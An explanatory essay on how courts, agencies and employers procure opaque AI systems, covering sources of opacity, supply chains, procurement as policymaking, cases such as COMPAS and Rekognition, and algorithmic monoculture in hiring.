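# Selling opaque AI systems to governments and companies: can the buyers evaluate them?

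## What is sold, who buys it and why it is hard to see inside

Courts, hospitals, schools, welfare offices and employers often buy AI systems from outside firms instead of building their own. In early 2026, the Superior Court of Los Angeles County bought software that drafts orders and writes research memos for judges, under a contract worth roughly $314,000 with a company named Learned Hand. The software runs on language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026), a CalMatters story, reports that six judges and their research attorneys were using it, mainly on civil cases. The contract also includes plans to test it in criminal, family and probate cases.

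Outsiders can learn little about how well the software works. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results when the story appeared. The court would not describe in detail how it will decide whether the tool is fit for criminal cases. A spokesperson said the court expects the same of the tool as of a law clerk, and that regular use is months or even years away. In announcing the deal, Learned Hand quoted the presiding judge's assurance that judges make the final decisions.

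Core social institutions are bodies whose decisions determine people's liberty, health, income, schooling or work, such as courts, hospitals, welfare offices, schools and large employers. An off-the-shelf system is an AI product that a firm builds for many customers and sells with little or no change for each buyer. The seller is the firm that contracts with the buyer, whether or not it built the underlying model. Procurement is the formal process by which an organisation, usually a public one, chooses and contracts for goods and services. A system is opaque when the buyer cannot learn how it works, what data went into it or how well it performs, whatever the reason.

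Most of these institutions have little choice but to buy. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) covers seven US cities, five of which had no capacity to develop AI themselves. It also cites US Senator Gary Peters, who said in 2023 that federal agencies had bought more than half of their AI tools from commercial sellers.

### Products for one task and models for any task

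Some AI products do a single job. A sepsis alarm checks hospital records for signs of a life-threatening reaction to infection. A recidivism score estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again, and a CV screener ranks job applicants. Each takes a known kind of input and returns one kind of output, so a buyer can write down what it wants and count how often the product delivers it.

A hospital could test the sepsis alarm on the records of 1,000 past patients, 50 of whom had sepsis. If the alarm flags 100 patients, 30 of them correctly, its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Its positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct, is 30 out of 100, or 30%. This test is part of validation, which means checking on suitable cases that a system does what it is meant to do in the place where it will be used. Validation is harder for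 courts and employers because they can't find out how the defendants they detained would have behaved if released, or how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

Buyers of a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, usually subscribe first, and their staff work out afterwards what to use it for. The seller therefore cannot have tested it for each use. One caseworker may use it to tidy up a letter and another to summarise a family's file, and a good result on the letter is weak evidence that the model will summarise the file well. A summary also has no single right answer to score it against. The output can change with the wording of the request, and the maker may replace the model during the subscription.

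US federal agencies can order AI models from a schedule of products with pre-negotiated prices. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* describes how the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the schedule (OpenAI and Anthropic had offered theirs for as little as a dollar). Agencies that order from it don't have to run their own federal compliance checks. Those checks cover price and federal rules. They cannot establish that a model performs a particular task accurately, such as summarising benefit appeals, because nobody knows at that stage what a buyer will use it for.

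Learned Hand's product falls between the two types. It is sold for one line of work but is built on general-purpose models, and the court's criteria for it include sound analysis and neutral writing. A judge can assess a human clerk on those criteria by reading the clerk's work and asking questions. Before software can be tested on them, someone has to decide what counts as an error and who grades the answers.

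### Four sources of opacity

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) gives the standard account of why such systems are hard to see into. It looks at classifiers such as spam filters, fraud detectors and credit scores, and separates three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the nature of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they run. The distinction matters to buyers because a remedy for one form may not reduce another.

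Some opacity comes from secrecy. The seller knows what data it used and how the system scored in tests but declines to say, often on the ground that the information is a trade secret. A law, a condition of bidding or a contract term can require disclosure. Where the seller has a real secret to protect, an auditor can inspect the system in confidence. How much the auditor learns depends on the access. Black-box access lets the auditor only send the system inputs and see its outputs, while white-box access also lets them inspect the model's internal parameters and computations. Buyers seem to make little use of their contracts to require transparency. Kim and Kesari (2026), in the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 5.3% of the provisions dealt with transparency.

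Disclosure does little for a buyer who lacks the expertise to interpret it. One city privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asks sellers for a standard measure of statistical fit but does not know whether the number they provide is good. Hiring, training and advice from other governments can help. So could a trusted third party that certifies products, which several of the city employees wanted.

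Complexity can also make a system opaque, even to its maker. Training a large model sets a vast number of numerical parameters, none of which corresponds to a reason a person could give for a decision. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that developers themselves struggle to interpret how deep-learning systems reach their outputs. A buyer can test what the system does instead of asking why, or choose a simpler system. Simpler systems can be less capable, however, as CV screening shows. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) compares the main techniques. Older screeners score the overlap of weighted keywords between a CV and a job description. A recruiter can check that score more or less by eye, but the method captures meaning poorly, so an applicant who describes the right skill in other words may lose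 out. Newer screeners turn both texts into long lists of numbers that capture meaning better, or use a language model for the whole comparison, and are much harder to audit.

The supply chain is a fourth source of opacity, and it has grown with general-purpose models. A seller that builds on another firm's model may not know the answers to the buyer's questions. If the Los Angeles court asked what material the models behind its software were trained on, Learned Hand could pass on only what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose. The question would go unanswered even if the seller were candid and the buyer expert.

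### What a seller cannot know about its own product

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes these arrangements as directed graphs. Each model or dataset is a node, and an arrow runs from each component to anything built from it. One example is a hiring tool that relies on a chain of three programs. The first turns scanned pages into text, the second extracts information from the text, and the third uses that information to predict the candidate's quality. The third program's output feeds the tool that the employer uses. Another example is an app that summarises doctors' visits. One company trains the language model, a second adapts it for medical use, and two unrelated hospitals supply the data for the adaptation.

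A firm in such a chain usually knows which components feed into its own, and sometimes which components feed into those. It can't see interactions between components further back. For example, a firm might adapt a bought model with a new dataset without knowing that the dataset derives from the model's original training data. The adapted model may then be overconfident on the overlapping cases, and the firm has no reason to look for the fault.

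Hopkins and colleagues also compare the components to ingredients in a soup rather than Lego bricks, because it is hard to tell from the finished model alone which one produced which behaviour. An update by the model's maker can break a product further down the chain, and in the worst case the seller cannot restore the old behaviour by changing anything at its own step. Hopkins and colleagues' theoretical results and experiments show that explanations become less faithful as a chain grows longer and wider, which is a problem for an applicant or claimant who asks for reasons. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* points out that few if any standards exist for explanations that cross from one firm to another, so it is unclear whether an account of the last model's output would be enough.

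One thing that can be hidden from a buyer is the system prompt, a standing instruction that a firm places ahead of whatever the user types. Each firm in the supply chain can add its own. *Position is Power* (2025) observes that when a model starts to show bias against some group, an organisation cannot tell whether its own prompt, an earlier firm's prompt or the combination caused it.

Part of this opacity comes from secrecy by suppliers further up the chain. Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to trace what a firm can find out, under the European Union's AI Act, when it builds a CV screener on another company's model. The firm that builds the screener has the legal duty to show that it meets the Act's requirements. The model's maker has to give that firm only high-level information about the model, its development and the origin of its data. The detailed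 specification, including the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices, goes only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. Trade secrecy explains much of that gap, but it does not explain the hidden interactions, which can arise when no firm is withholding anything and none knows how the whole system fits together.

Remedies also have to involve the companies that supply the seller's models. The AI Act calls for a written agreement between the model's maker and the firm that builds on it, setting out what information and technical access the builder will get. It also encourages the AI Office to recommend standard terms for these agreements. According to Punzi and colleagues, those terms had still not appeared in November 2026. They also note that the makers of large models hold most of the bargaining power, so a small seller may get little by asking. A buyer can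 at least require its own seller to name the models it uses and to give notice when they change. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, help somewhat, though *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) warns that the layers of software between an open model and the customer can remain opaque.

Despite these problems, supply chains have benefits. Hopkins and colleagues regard them as a sign of a maturing industry, in which firms specialise and costs fall. Few courts or school districts could afford to train a language model from scratch.

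### The six steps of a public purchase

Johnson and colleagues found that city employees tended to follow six steps, outlined below, when they put a purchase out to competitive bidding.

1. A department states a need, for instance to clear a backlog of appeals.
2. It publishes a solicitation. A common type is the request for proposals, which sets out the need and the outcomes the city expects, and to which sellers reply in detail.
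3. Staff score the proposals. In one city ten evaluators could each give a seller 1 to 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the qualifications of the team. They then met to choose three sellers for a live demonstration.
4. The two sides agree a contract, usually starting from templates that their lawyers have written. It fixes the price and the period, and it may settle who pays if somebody sues over bias.
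5. Officials approve it. Some cities put every contract to a vote of the city council, and others do not.
6. Staff manage the contract: they train users, watch performance, deal with incidents and decide whether to renew. By this time the buyer may face lock-in, the state in which changing supplier has become too costly or disruptive.

This sequence works better for buying school buses than for buying software of uncertain quality. The cities in the study could not use systems behind a seller's paywall until they had signed a contract. Cities also skip several steps in many AI purchases, because the tool is free or cheap or because they adopt a contract that another government negotiated.

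A purchase does not always begin with a need. Nevada's employment agency first discussed AI for unemployment claims with Google during a sales call, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. Over the following months, the agency ran dozens of trials on transcripts of appeal hearings, judged the product solid and agreed to a $1 million contract. The launch was later delayed because the product was less accurate than the agency wanted. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* put the total price at $2.6 million. In Britain, officials at the science and technology department told Privacy International that their dealings with AI companies were "collaborations" and not procurement, because they mean to scale the tools up instead of using them as they come.

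Private companies buy under fewer rules than governments do. A company does not ordinarily have to advertise its need, take competing bids or put the contract before elected officials, and it can try a product with one team and sign the next day. The public has fewer ways to find out what a company bought. CalMatters obtained some of its material on California's courts through public records requests, which do not apply to private employers. A company may also take on more of the legal burden than it expects. In the case Punzi and colleagues examined, a bank that builds its own CV screener on a bought model becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act, and its human resources department is the user.

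### How large the market is

The largest recent figures are for the US federal government. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026) counts 1,743 federal AI contracts. Obligated spending, the money that agencies have legally committed, rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026. Potential value, the most that the contracts could pay out if agencies took up every option, rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. Obligated spending is the better guide to what agencies have bought, because they may not take up every option.

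Very little of the potential value of federal AI contracts concerns the institutions discussed here, because the Department of Defense held 98.9% of it. That leaves roughly $1 billion for all other agencies combined. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) reports $138 million for the Department of Health and Human Services and AI contracts at only 28 of 441 federal agencies.

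Most courts, schools and welfare offices in the United States belong to states, counties and cities, where counts of AI contracts are less complete and the contracts are smaller. Kim and Kesari identified more than 1,000 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. They also found a median value of about $1 million in a separate set of more than 600 state contracts, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center compiled in 2023.

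The available figures for businesses measure AI use, which includes free tools and systems that firms built themselves. Hopkins and colleagues (2025) cited reports in which between 35% and 67% of businesses said they had integrated AI into their operations. The wide range suggests that the reports surveyed different groups or counted different things as use. Neither percentage shows how many employers have bought a system that helps decide whom to hire.

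## The argument that a purchased system changes the institution

An institution that buys a decision system also adopts choices its makers have already made. Police departments in the US have used Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition software, to help identify suspects. The software reports a match when its confidence passes a threshold, which Amazon set at 80% by default. Amazon's documentation recommended at least 99% for many police uses, but a department had to change the setting itself. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested the software with the default setting, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrestees. A disproportionate number of the 28 were Black or Latino.

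A low match threshold finds more suspects but also implicates more innocent people. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) treats the choice of threshold as a policy question, because data can't determine how many false matches are worth one true match. A department that leaves the threshold at its default is still making that policy choice.

Critics of such purchases build a general argument from cases like this one:

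1. Anyone who builds a decision system has to choose what it predicts, which errors to tolerate and whose data to count.
2. When an institution buys the system, the seller makes most of those choices.
3. Staff tend to follow the output, so the seller's choices settle real cases.
4. Choices that settle many cases at once are policy. Public bodies normally owe the public a process for making policy, with stated reasons, expert advice and a chance to object, and procurement requires none of that.

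On this argument, a government makes policy by buying the system, without the process that policy normally needs, even if the system is accurate. The argument applies only in part to private employers, who owe the public no such process. With employers, the worry is that a seller's choices determine who gets an interview, and that the employer may not know what those choices were.

### How the argument developed

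Crawford and Calo made an early version of this argument in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (*Nature*, 2016). They objected that hospitals and courts were already using AI systems although researchers had no agreed way to assess the lasting effects on the people concerned. They thought the usual safeguards started too late. For example, methods for designing human values into a product tend to assume that someone will build it, and give little help in deciding whether a hospital should have it. Crawford and Calo proposed studying a system's social effects at every stage, from conception to regulation.

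One example shows how an institution's practices can distort a model. A machine-learning technique for predicting complications of pneumonia worked well in most situations but rated patients with asthma as safe to send home, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records as people who had needed further care. Another hospital that bought a model trained on those records would get the error without the routine of sending asthma patients to intensive care.

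A year later the AI Now Institute, a research group then at New York University, published *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017). It recommended that core public agencies, such as those responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, stop using "black box" systems. These included systems licensed from outside sellers, pre-trained models that nobody had reviewed or validated, and software that agencies wrote themselves. The minimum requirement was that such systems be open to public auditing, testing and review, which a complex model could meet even if nobody could fully explain its outputs.

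In a post accompanying the report, the AI Now Institute compared AI systems to new drugs, which must pass trials before release and which regulators keep monitoring afterwards. The comparison fits a sepsis alarm better than a general-purpose model, which has no single stated use to test.

Mulligan and Bamberger, scholars at the University of California, Berkeley, made the legal part of the argument in 2019. They explained why public agencies could buy such systems without asking the questions they would ask about a new regulation.

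### What the seller decides

They argue that policy can enter a system through what it optimises, what it predicts, the type of model, the training data and the way staff interact with it. Many of these choices look like routine engineering. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery shops from accepting food stamps after software flagged their sales as probable fraud. The warning signs included large purchases made minutes apart and totals in whole dollars. The shops served East African Muslim families. A newspaper reporter found that women in this community often shopped in groups, made few trips because they lacked transport, and ordered halal meat by the dollar instead of by the pound. The software had judged every shop against a single pattern of normal shopping. Whether to model communities separately is a policy decision about whose habits to take into account.

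The choice of what to predict can matter even more. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but nobody can observe every crime, so risk scores predict re-arrest instead. People in heavily patrolled areas are more likely to be arrested than people elsewhere who behave the same way, so the scores rate them as higher risk. PredPol, which dozens of US police departments adopted, used a model from seismology that treated crimes like earthquakes setting off aftershocks nearby, although crimes need not spread that way.

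A criminal case provides the clearest evidence that sellers make such choices. Wisconsin used COMPAS, a recidivism score sold by Northpointe, in sentencing. A defendant named Loomis challenged this, partly because the score might take his gender into account. The state replied that the software compares each offender with a reference group of the same gender. No court, up to and including the Wisconsin Supreme Court, could establish how the software used gender. In 2017 the US Solicitor General told the US Supreme Court that the use of gender in such scores raised a serious constitutional question, but he advised against hearing the case because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that Wisconsin had ever deliberated about the use of gender. The state had also not checked the score on its own population, although a report it received had stressed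 the need to do so.

Wisconsin was not unusual. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to address or how to measure its success.

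Buyers keep some choices. A police department can raise Rekognition's threshold, and an employer can influence a custom hiring model by choosing which current employees serve as examples of success. An agency that writes its own software also makes policy through design, which is why Campolo and colleagues included such software in their recommendation. But that agency can find out from its own programmers what they chose, while a buyer has to ask the seller, who may refuse to answer or may not know.

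### Whether staff follow the output

If officials freely ignored bad outputs, the seller's choices would matter much less. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that officials don't, mainly because of their incentives. Some jurisdictions require judges who depart from a risk score to explain why on the record, which takes time. A judge who releases someone against the score's recommendation also takes the blame if that person offends again, so following the score is safer. The Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to counter this by requiring that sentencing judges receive written warnings about COMPAS, including that its workings were secret and that it had not been checked locally. Mulligan and Bamberger doubt that judges have the expertise to act on such warnings. They give reasons to expect judges to defer to the scores, but they don't measure how much judges do.

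*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games and tells employers whom it recommends. The researchers did not see the employers' final decisions. They treat a negative recommendation as a rejection because each position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for recruiters to read. They also cite a study of smaller applicant pools in which people ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time. Staff therefore seem to exercise more judgement when they have time, and an institution that buys software to clear a backlog is usually short of time.

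Overriding a system is not always an improvement. Bommasani and colleagues cite studies in which employers who followed algorithmic recommendations found better or less conventional recruits, and another in which recruiters guided by an algorithm discriminated more than recruiters working alone. Even when a person must make the final decision, that person may correct the software's errors, repeat them or add new ones.

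### What procurement leaves out

When a US federal agency writes a regulation, the Administrative Procedure Act generally obliges it to publish a proposal and consider public comments. The Act exempts matters of agency management and contracts. Procurement rules concern price, fair competition and the integrity of bidding, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge the result. A defendant or benefit claimant has no comparable way to object to the purchase. The Internal Revenue Service has described its use of predictive models as internal enforcement policy that needs no public feedback during development.

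Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat choosing an AI system as policymaking when the system's design limits their later discretion or settles a question of values. Under their proposal, agencies would draw on a shared centre of technical experts, publish assessments of a system's likely effects and consult the public. The agencies would also prefer systems that show staff the value judgements built into them and let staff contest the results.

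Parts of this have a precedent. In 1969 a federal advisory body recommended ending the exemption for contracts, benefits and similar matters, and the Department of Agriculture voluntarily took public comments on such rules from 1971 to 2013. It was therefore taking comments in 2002, when its fraud software led it to bar the grocery shops. A general duty to consult evidently reveals a design choice only if someone recognises it as a choice and puts it to the public. Agencies without technical staff will find that hard even if the law requires them to consult.

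### The power of a few firms

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) widened the argument in *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute's report for that year, which is mainly about who gains power when institutions adopt AI. They describe a market dominated by Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and note that Microsoft backs OpenAI while Amazon and Google back Anthropic. They argue that these firms' products make institutions harder to understand for the people they serve and displace the expertise of trained staff, such as teachers. They also say that AI use is often coercive, because the people it judges cannot opt out or seek a remedy.

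Even if every court and school district in a country held a careful public process before buying, they could all end up dependent on the same few suppliers. Those suppliers could then raise prices, change their models or withdraw features, and their customers would have little leverage. The Los Angeles court's Learned Hand software, for instance, runs on models from three of the six firms that Brennan and colleagues name.

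The report's other claims vary in strength. The AI Now Institute says that AI is consistently deployed in ways that make people's lives worse, but acknowledges in the same chapter that image-recognition systems have improved cancer screening and diagnosis. It cites a 2022 paper for its claim that AI systems often fail at basic tasks, but that paper predates the general-purpose models that institutions buy today. The argument about power does not need that claim, since Brennan and colleagues say their objection holds whether or not the technology works well. A more capable product could well make a buyer more dependent on its supplier.

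### When many institutions buy the same system

A purchase that looks harmless on its own can contribute to a problem that appears only when several buyers use the same system. Suppose that five employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same qualified person is 0.2 to the fifth power, or 1 in 3,125. If they share one system that gives each applicant the same result at every employer, the chance is 1 in 5. Out of 100,000 qualified people who apply to all five, 32 would be rejected by all five in the first case and 20,000 in the second.

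The average applicant suffers one wrongful rejection whether or not the employers share a system, but sharing concentrates the rejections on fewer people. Each employer also sees a 20% error rate either way, so none could discover the problem by testing the product on its own applicants.

Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting one crop everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can hurt employers as well as applicants. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked candidate still available. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking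 with the same mistakes, while the evaluators make their mistakes independently.

An independent opinion is valuable because it can catch an error. Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine a committee that has hired the first person on its list and needs one more. It could hire the second person on that list, or draw up a new list the next day and hire the highest-ranked person still available. If the new list also ranks the person already hired first, the committee is no worse off on average. If it ranks someone else first, that person is better on average than the old list's second choice, under the conditions of the model.

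The proof compares what each firm gains with what the two gain together. Write V(A) for the expected value of the first hire when that firm uses the algorithm, and V(H) when it uses a human evaluator. Write V(H|A) for the value of the second hire when that firm uses a human evaluator after its rival has used the algorithm, and so on for the other combinations. Now suppose that the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it has no preference between the two methods:

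V(A) + V(A|A) = V(H) + V(H|A)

The left side is also the total value of both hires when both firms use the algorithm. The second firm does better if its rival chose by a less accurate method, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind. So V(H|H) is greater than V(H|A), which gives:

V(A) + V(A|A) < V(H) + V(H|H)

The right side is now the total when both firms use human evaluators. With a slightly better algorithm, each firm does strictly better by using it whatever the other does, but together they still hire worse people than they would have without it.

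Suppose, in a small example of their model, that three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. Errors follow the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. If human evaluators put the best candidate first 57% of the time, two firms that rely on them hire people worth 4.48 in total, on average. If both firms switch to a shared algorithm that does so 59.5% of the time, the total falls slightly, to 4.47, even though each firm had good reason to switch. Sharing the algorithm gives a higher total than using human evaluators once its accuracy reaches about 61%.

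Later theoretical work also suggests that the loss to employers may be limited. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) responds to an earlier model in which monoculture could be arbitrarily worse than independent screening, and finds only a modest loss if firms choose rationally whether to adopt the common technology. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the total loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results improve greatly when firms take account of their rivals' use of a shared score instead of all interviewing the same top candidates. These models measure the total value of the people hired, which can be high even if some qualified people never get an interview.

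### What hiring records show

Until recently, researchers could only conjecture how often this happens to applicants, as *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) did. Bommasani and colleagues used the pymetrics records to follow the same people across employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of people chosen at random from its database. Only 42 of the 555 models served more than one company. But applicants' game results carried over to other applications for 330 days, so a poor session could count against someone at several companies.

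Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received a negative recommendation for all four, as did 4% of those who applied to ten positions for all ten. As a rough comparison, if each application had the average 41.8% chance of rejection and outcomes were independent, about 3% of people would be rejected for all four and about 1 in 6,000 for all ten. The researchers used a baseline that allows for differences between positions, and the observed rate exceeded it for every number of applications they examined. The figure for ten applications rests on few cases, about 20 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions.

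Real outcomes thus fall between the two extremes of the five-employer example. The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of the models. When the simulated applicants applied only to positions linked to their own by shared applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the outcomes were independent.

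Bommasani and colleagues examined what happens without a common seller by reanalysing an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies. The rejections fitted the pattern expected from independent decisions. The team suggests that centralised screening may explain the difference from the pymetrics results. The difference could also arise because the economists deliberately made the invented applicants similarly appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and someone who suits few jobs will be rejected repeatedly even by employers who judge independently. The pymetrics records contain no separate measure of ability, so they cannot be used to determine how many of the repeated rejections were wrong.

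Buying from a different seller may not restore independence either. Bommasani and colleagues note that models from different companies can reject the same people when they share training data or an underlying model. Many products are built on a few general-purpose models, so an employer that changes its supplier may get the same errors from the new product.

### The comparison with human decision-makers

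Human decisions are opaque and inconsistent too. Nobody can inspect how much weight a judge gives to remorse or a previous conviction, and two recruiters may disagree about the same CV. Crawford and Calo accept that AI will not necessarily be worse than people at guiding decisions and may help to detect human prejudice. Mulligan and Bamberger cite legal scholars who consider algorithms more accurate than human judgement. A buyer should therefore compare a system with the staff who would otherwise decide. Many of the cases critics cite do not include that comparison.

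The available figures on discrimination by people and by software are hard to compare, so they can't show which discriminates more. In the experiment with invented applicants, those with distinctively Black names faced discrimination in about 7% of positions. In the pymetrics data, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants under the US standard, meaning that their selection rate was below four-fifths of the most successful group's and the gap was statistically significant. The experiment compared similar CVs under different names, while the pymetrics study compared real applicants who may have differed in other ways. Some companies in the experiment probably also used algorithms.

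Inconsistency also affects people differently. Someone rejected for a job can apply elsewhere, and varied judgements give that person another chance. A defendant or benefit claimant usually faces one institution, where inconsistency means that the outcome depends on which official takes the case. A single system applied to everyone could be fairer to them if its rule is good.

The comparison does not resolve the complaint about process. People can challenge a welfare office's written rules in ways they cannot challenge a seller's settings. But many caseworkers' habits never went through public consultation. The argument is therefore strongest where a product replaces many differing judgements with one rule that nobody outside the seller has examined, and weaker where staff already applied an unexamined rule and the software makes that rule testable.

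### Correcting a shared system once for all

A shared system also has advantages over a thousand separate recruiters. Its maker can correct an error for every customer at once, and researchers can study it more easily. Bommasani and colleagues could run their simulation only because the models give the same answer whenever they receive the same data. No researcher could ask every recruiter at 156 companies to reassess the same 939 people.

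But someone has to find the error first, and pooled data can hide it. Researchers from pymetrics had pooled outcomes across all positions and found no racial gap large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got a similar result when they pooled the data. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. They found adverse impact only when they examined each position separately, and the affected positions had received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model it built. Most of its models served only one client each, so fixing one would not automatically fix the others.

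The study depended on pymetrics agreeing to share its data, and the researchers worry that their findings may discourage other companies from doing the same. They want legislators to consider requiring companies to give researchers access. A seller could design its system to reduce shared errors. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* examines a shared system that averages the independent estimates of many firms, which keeps far more information than giving every firm the same single estimate.

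### How fast institutions change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change their routines and rules before they can rely on it for consequential work. If they are right, institutions will have time to test products and drop the bad ones. Brennan and colleagues (2025), however, describe schools, hospitals and government services as under immense pressure to adopt AI at full speed.

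Institutions seem to adopt AI at different speeds. The small number of US federal agencies with AI contracts and the Los Angeles court's cautious trial of its software both fit the slower forecast. Employers have moved faster. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2021 report in which more than 90% of US employers used software to screen or rank applicants. Even when adoption is slow overall, a single early purchase can affect many people. Wisconsin's courts could apply COMPAS to thousands of defendants while most other public offices had bought nothing comparable.

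## Deciding whether to buy, and which purchases are reviewed

An institution can most easily decide not to buy before it has chosen a product. It can still ask what decision the system would serve, whether any system could do the job, and how well its own staff do it now. When a purchase begins with a sales call, as Nevada's did, the agency tends to see a product before it has defined the problem.

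The decision that the system will support has to be specific. If a college wants to choose which 100 first-year students get a tutor this term, it knows whom the system must compare and what staff will do with the result. "Reducing dropout" is too vague a purpose to guide the purchase.

### Whether any product could do the job

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that scholars, journalists and policymakers assume AI systems work when they debate whether the systems are fair or explainable. A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms, so the paper argues for settling whether a system works first.

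Johnson and colleagues found that cities' ordinary software reviews cover matters such as security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. Reviewers do not usually check whether the product works, because they too assume that the programmers made it do what the specification required. One city team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the seller.

Raji and colleagues sorted 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 by cause. Some products were meant for tasks no product could do. Others had faults in their design or construction, broke down in conditions the developers had not foreseen, or lacked abilities the seller had advertised. The incidents came largely from a database of AI controversies journalists help compile, so they show how AI products fail but not how often.

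Impossible tasks matter most when a buyer is deciding whether to purchase, because neither testing nor negotiation can make them possible. One example is software that claims to detect criminality from a face, since nothing plausible connects facial features to criminality. Predictive policing fails in practice because nobody has an accurate record of all crimes, and the same gap limits recidivism scores.

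To check whether a system can be validated, a buyer can try to describe the record that would show, a year later, whether the system had been right. If no such record could exist, nobody can validate the system. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) contains similar questions about the task and the data, based on validity theory, which concerns whether a measurement captures what it should.

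AI systems can now do many things they could not do in 2021, so a buyer should check the date of any claim that AI can't do a task. More capable systems can still have missing records, and customers can still misjudge them. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) applies Raji and colleagues' categories to general-purpose models and adds that some faults may appear only in real use.

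The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, started cancelling visas based on voice-recognition results that it lacked the expertise to check. After the BBC exposed cheating by international students in English exams, the testing company ETS had used voice recognition to look for people who sat the exam for someone else. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office did not at first consult an outside expert. Experts for the two sides later gave error rates ranging from 1% to 30%, which would mean between about 340 and 10,000 mistakes among the roughly 34,000 tests classed as invalid.

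Buyers sometimes go ahead with a project despite clear evidence of failure. Raji and colleagues write that New York's transport authority went ahead with face recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. The MD Anderson cancer centre cancelled its contracts for IBM's Watson system, but only after spending $62 million over several years.

### When a good prediction is not enough

Some products can do what the seller promises and still be the wrong basis for a decision. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue this about systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. Their definition covers COMPAS but excludes PredPol, which forecasts crime in places, and the Los Angeles court's drafting software, which makes no forecast about anyone.

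The team searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 examples and studied eight, including COMPAS, a hiring platform and a tool that identifies students likely to drop out. They raise seven objections, five of which would remain even if the predictions improved. The other two are about accuracy. The training data rarely match the place where a tool is used, and people's lives are hard to predict by any method.

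One of the five is that a prediction doesn't show whom an intervention will help. Suppose the college gives its 100 tutoring places to the students at highest risk of dropping out. Without tutoring, 80 of them would drop out, but most of those 80 are moving to another city, so tutoring would keep only eight (10%). Among another 100 students at lower risk, only 50 would drop out, but they are struggling with coursework, and tutoring would keep 20 (40%). The college could therefore have perfectly accurate risk scores and still tutor the wrong group. To learn which group tutoring would help more, it would have to study the effects of tutoring, for instance through a trial.

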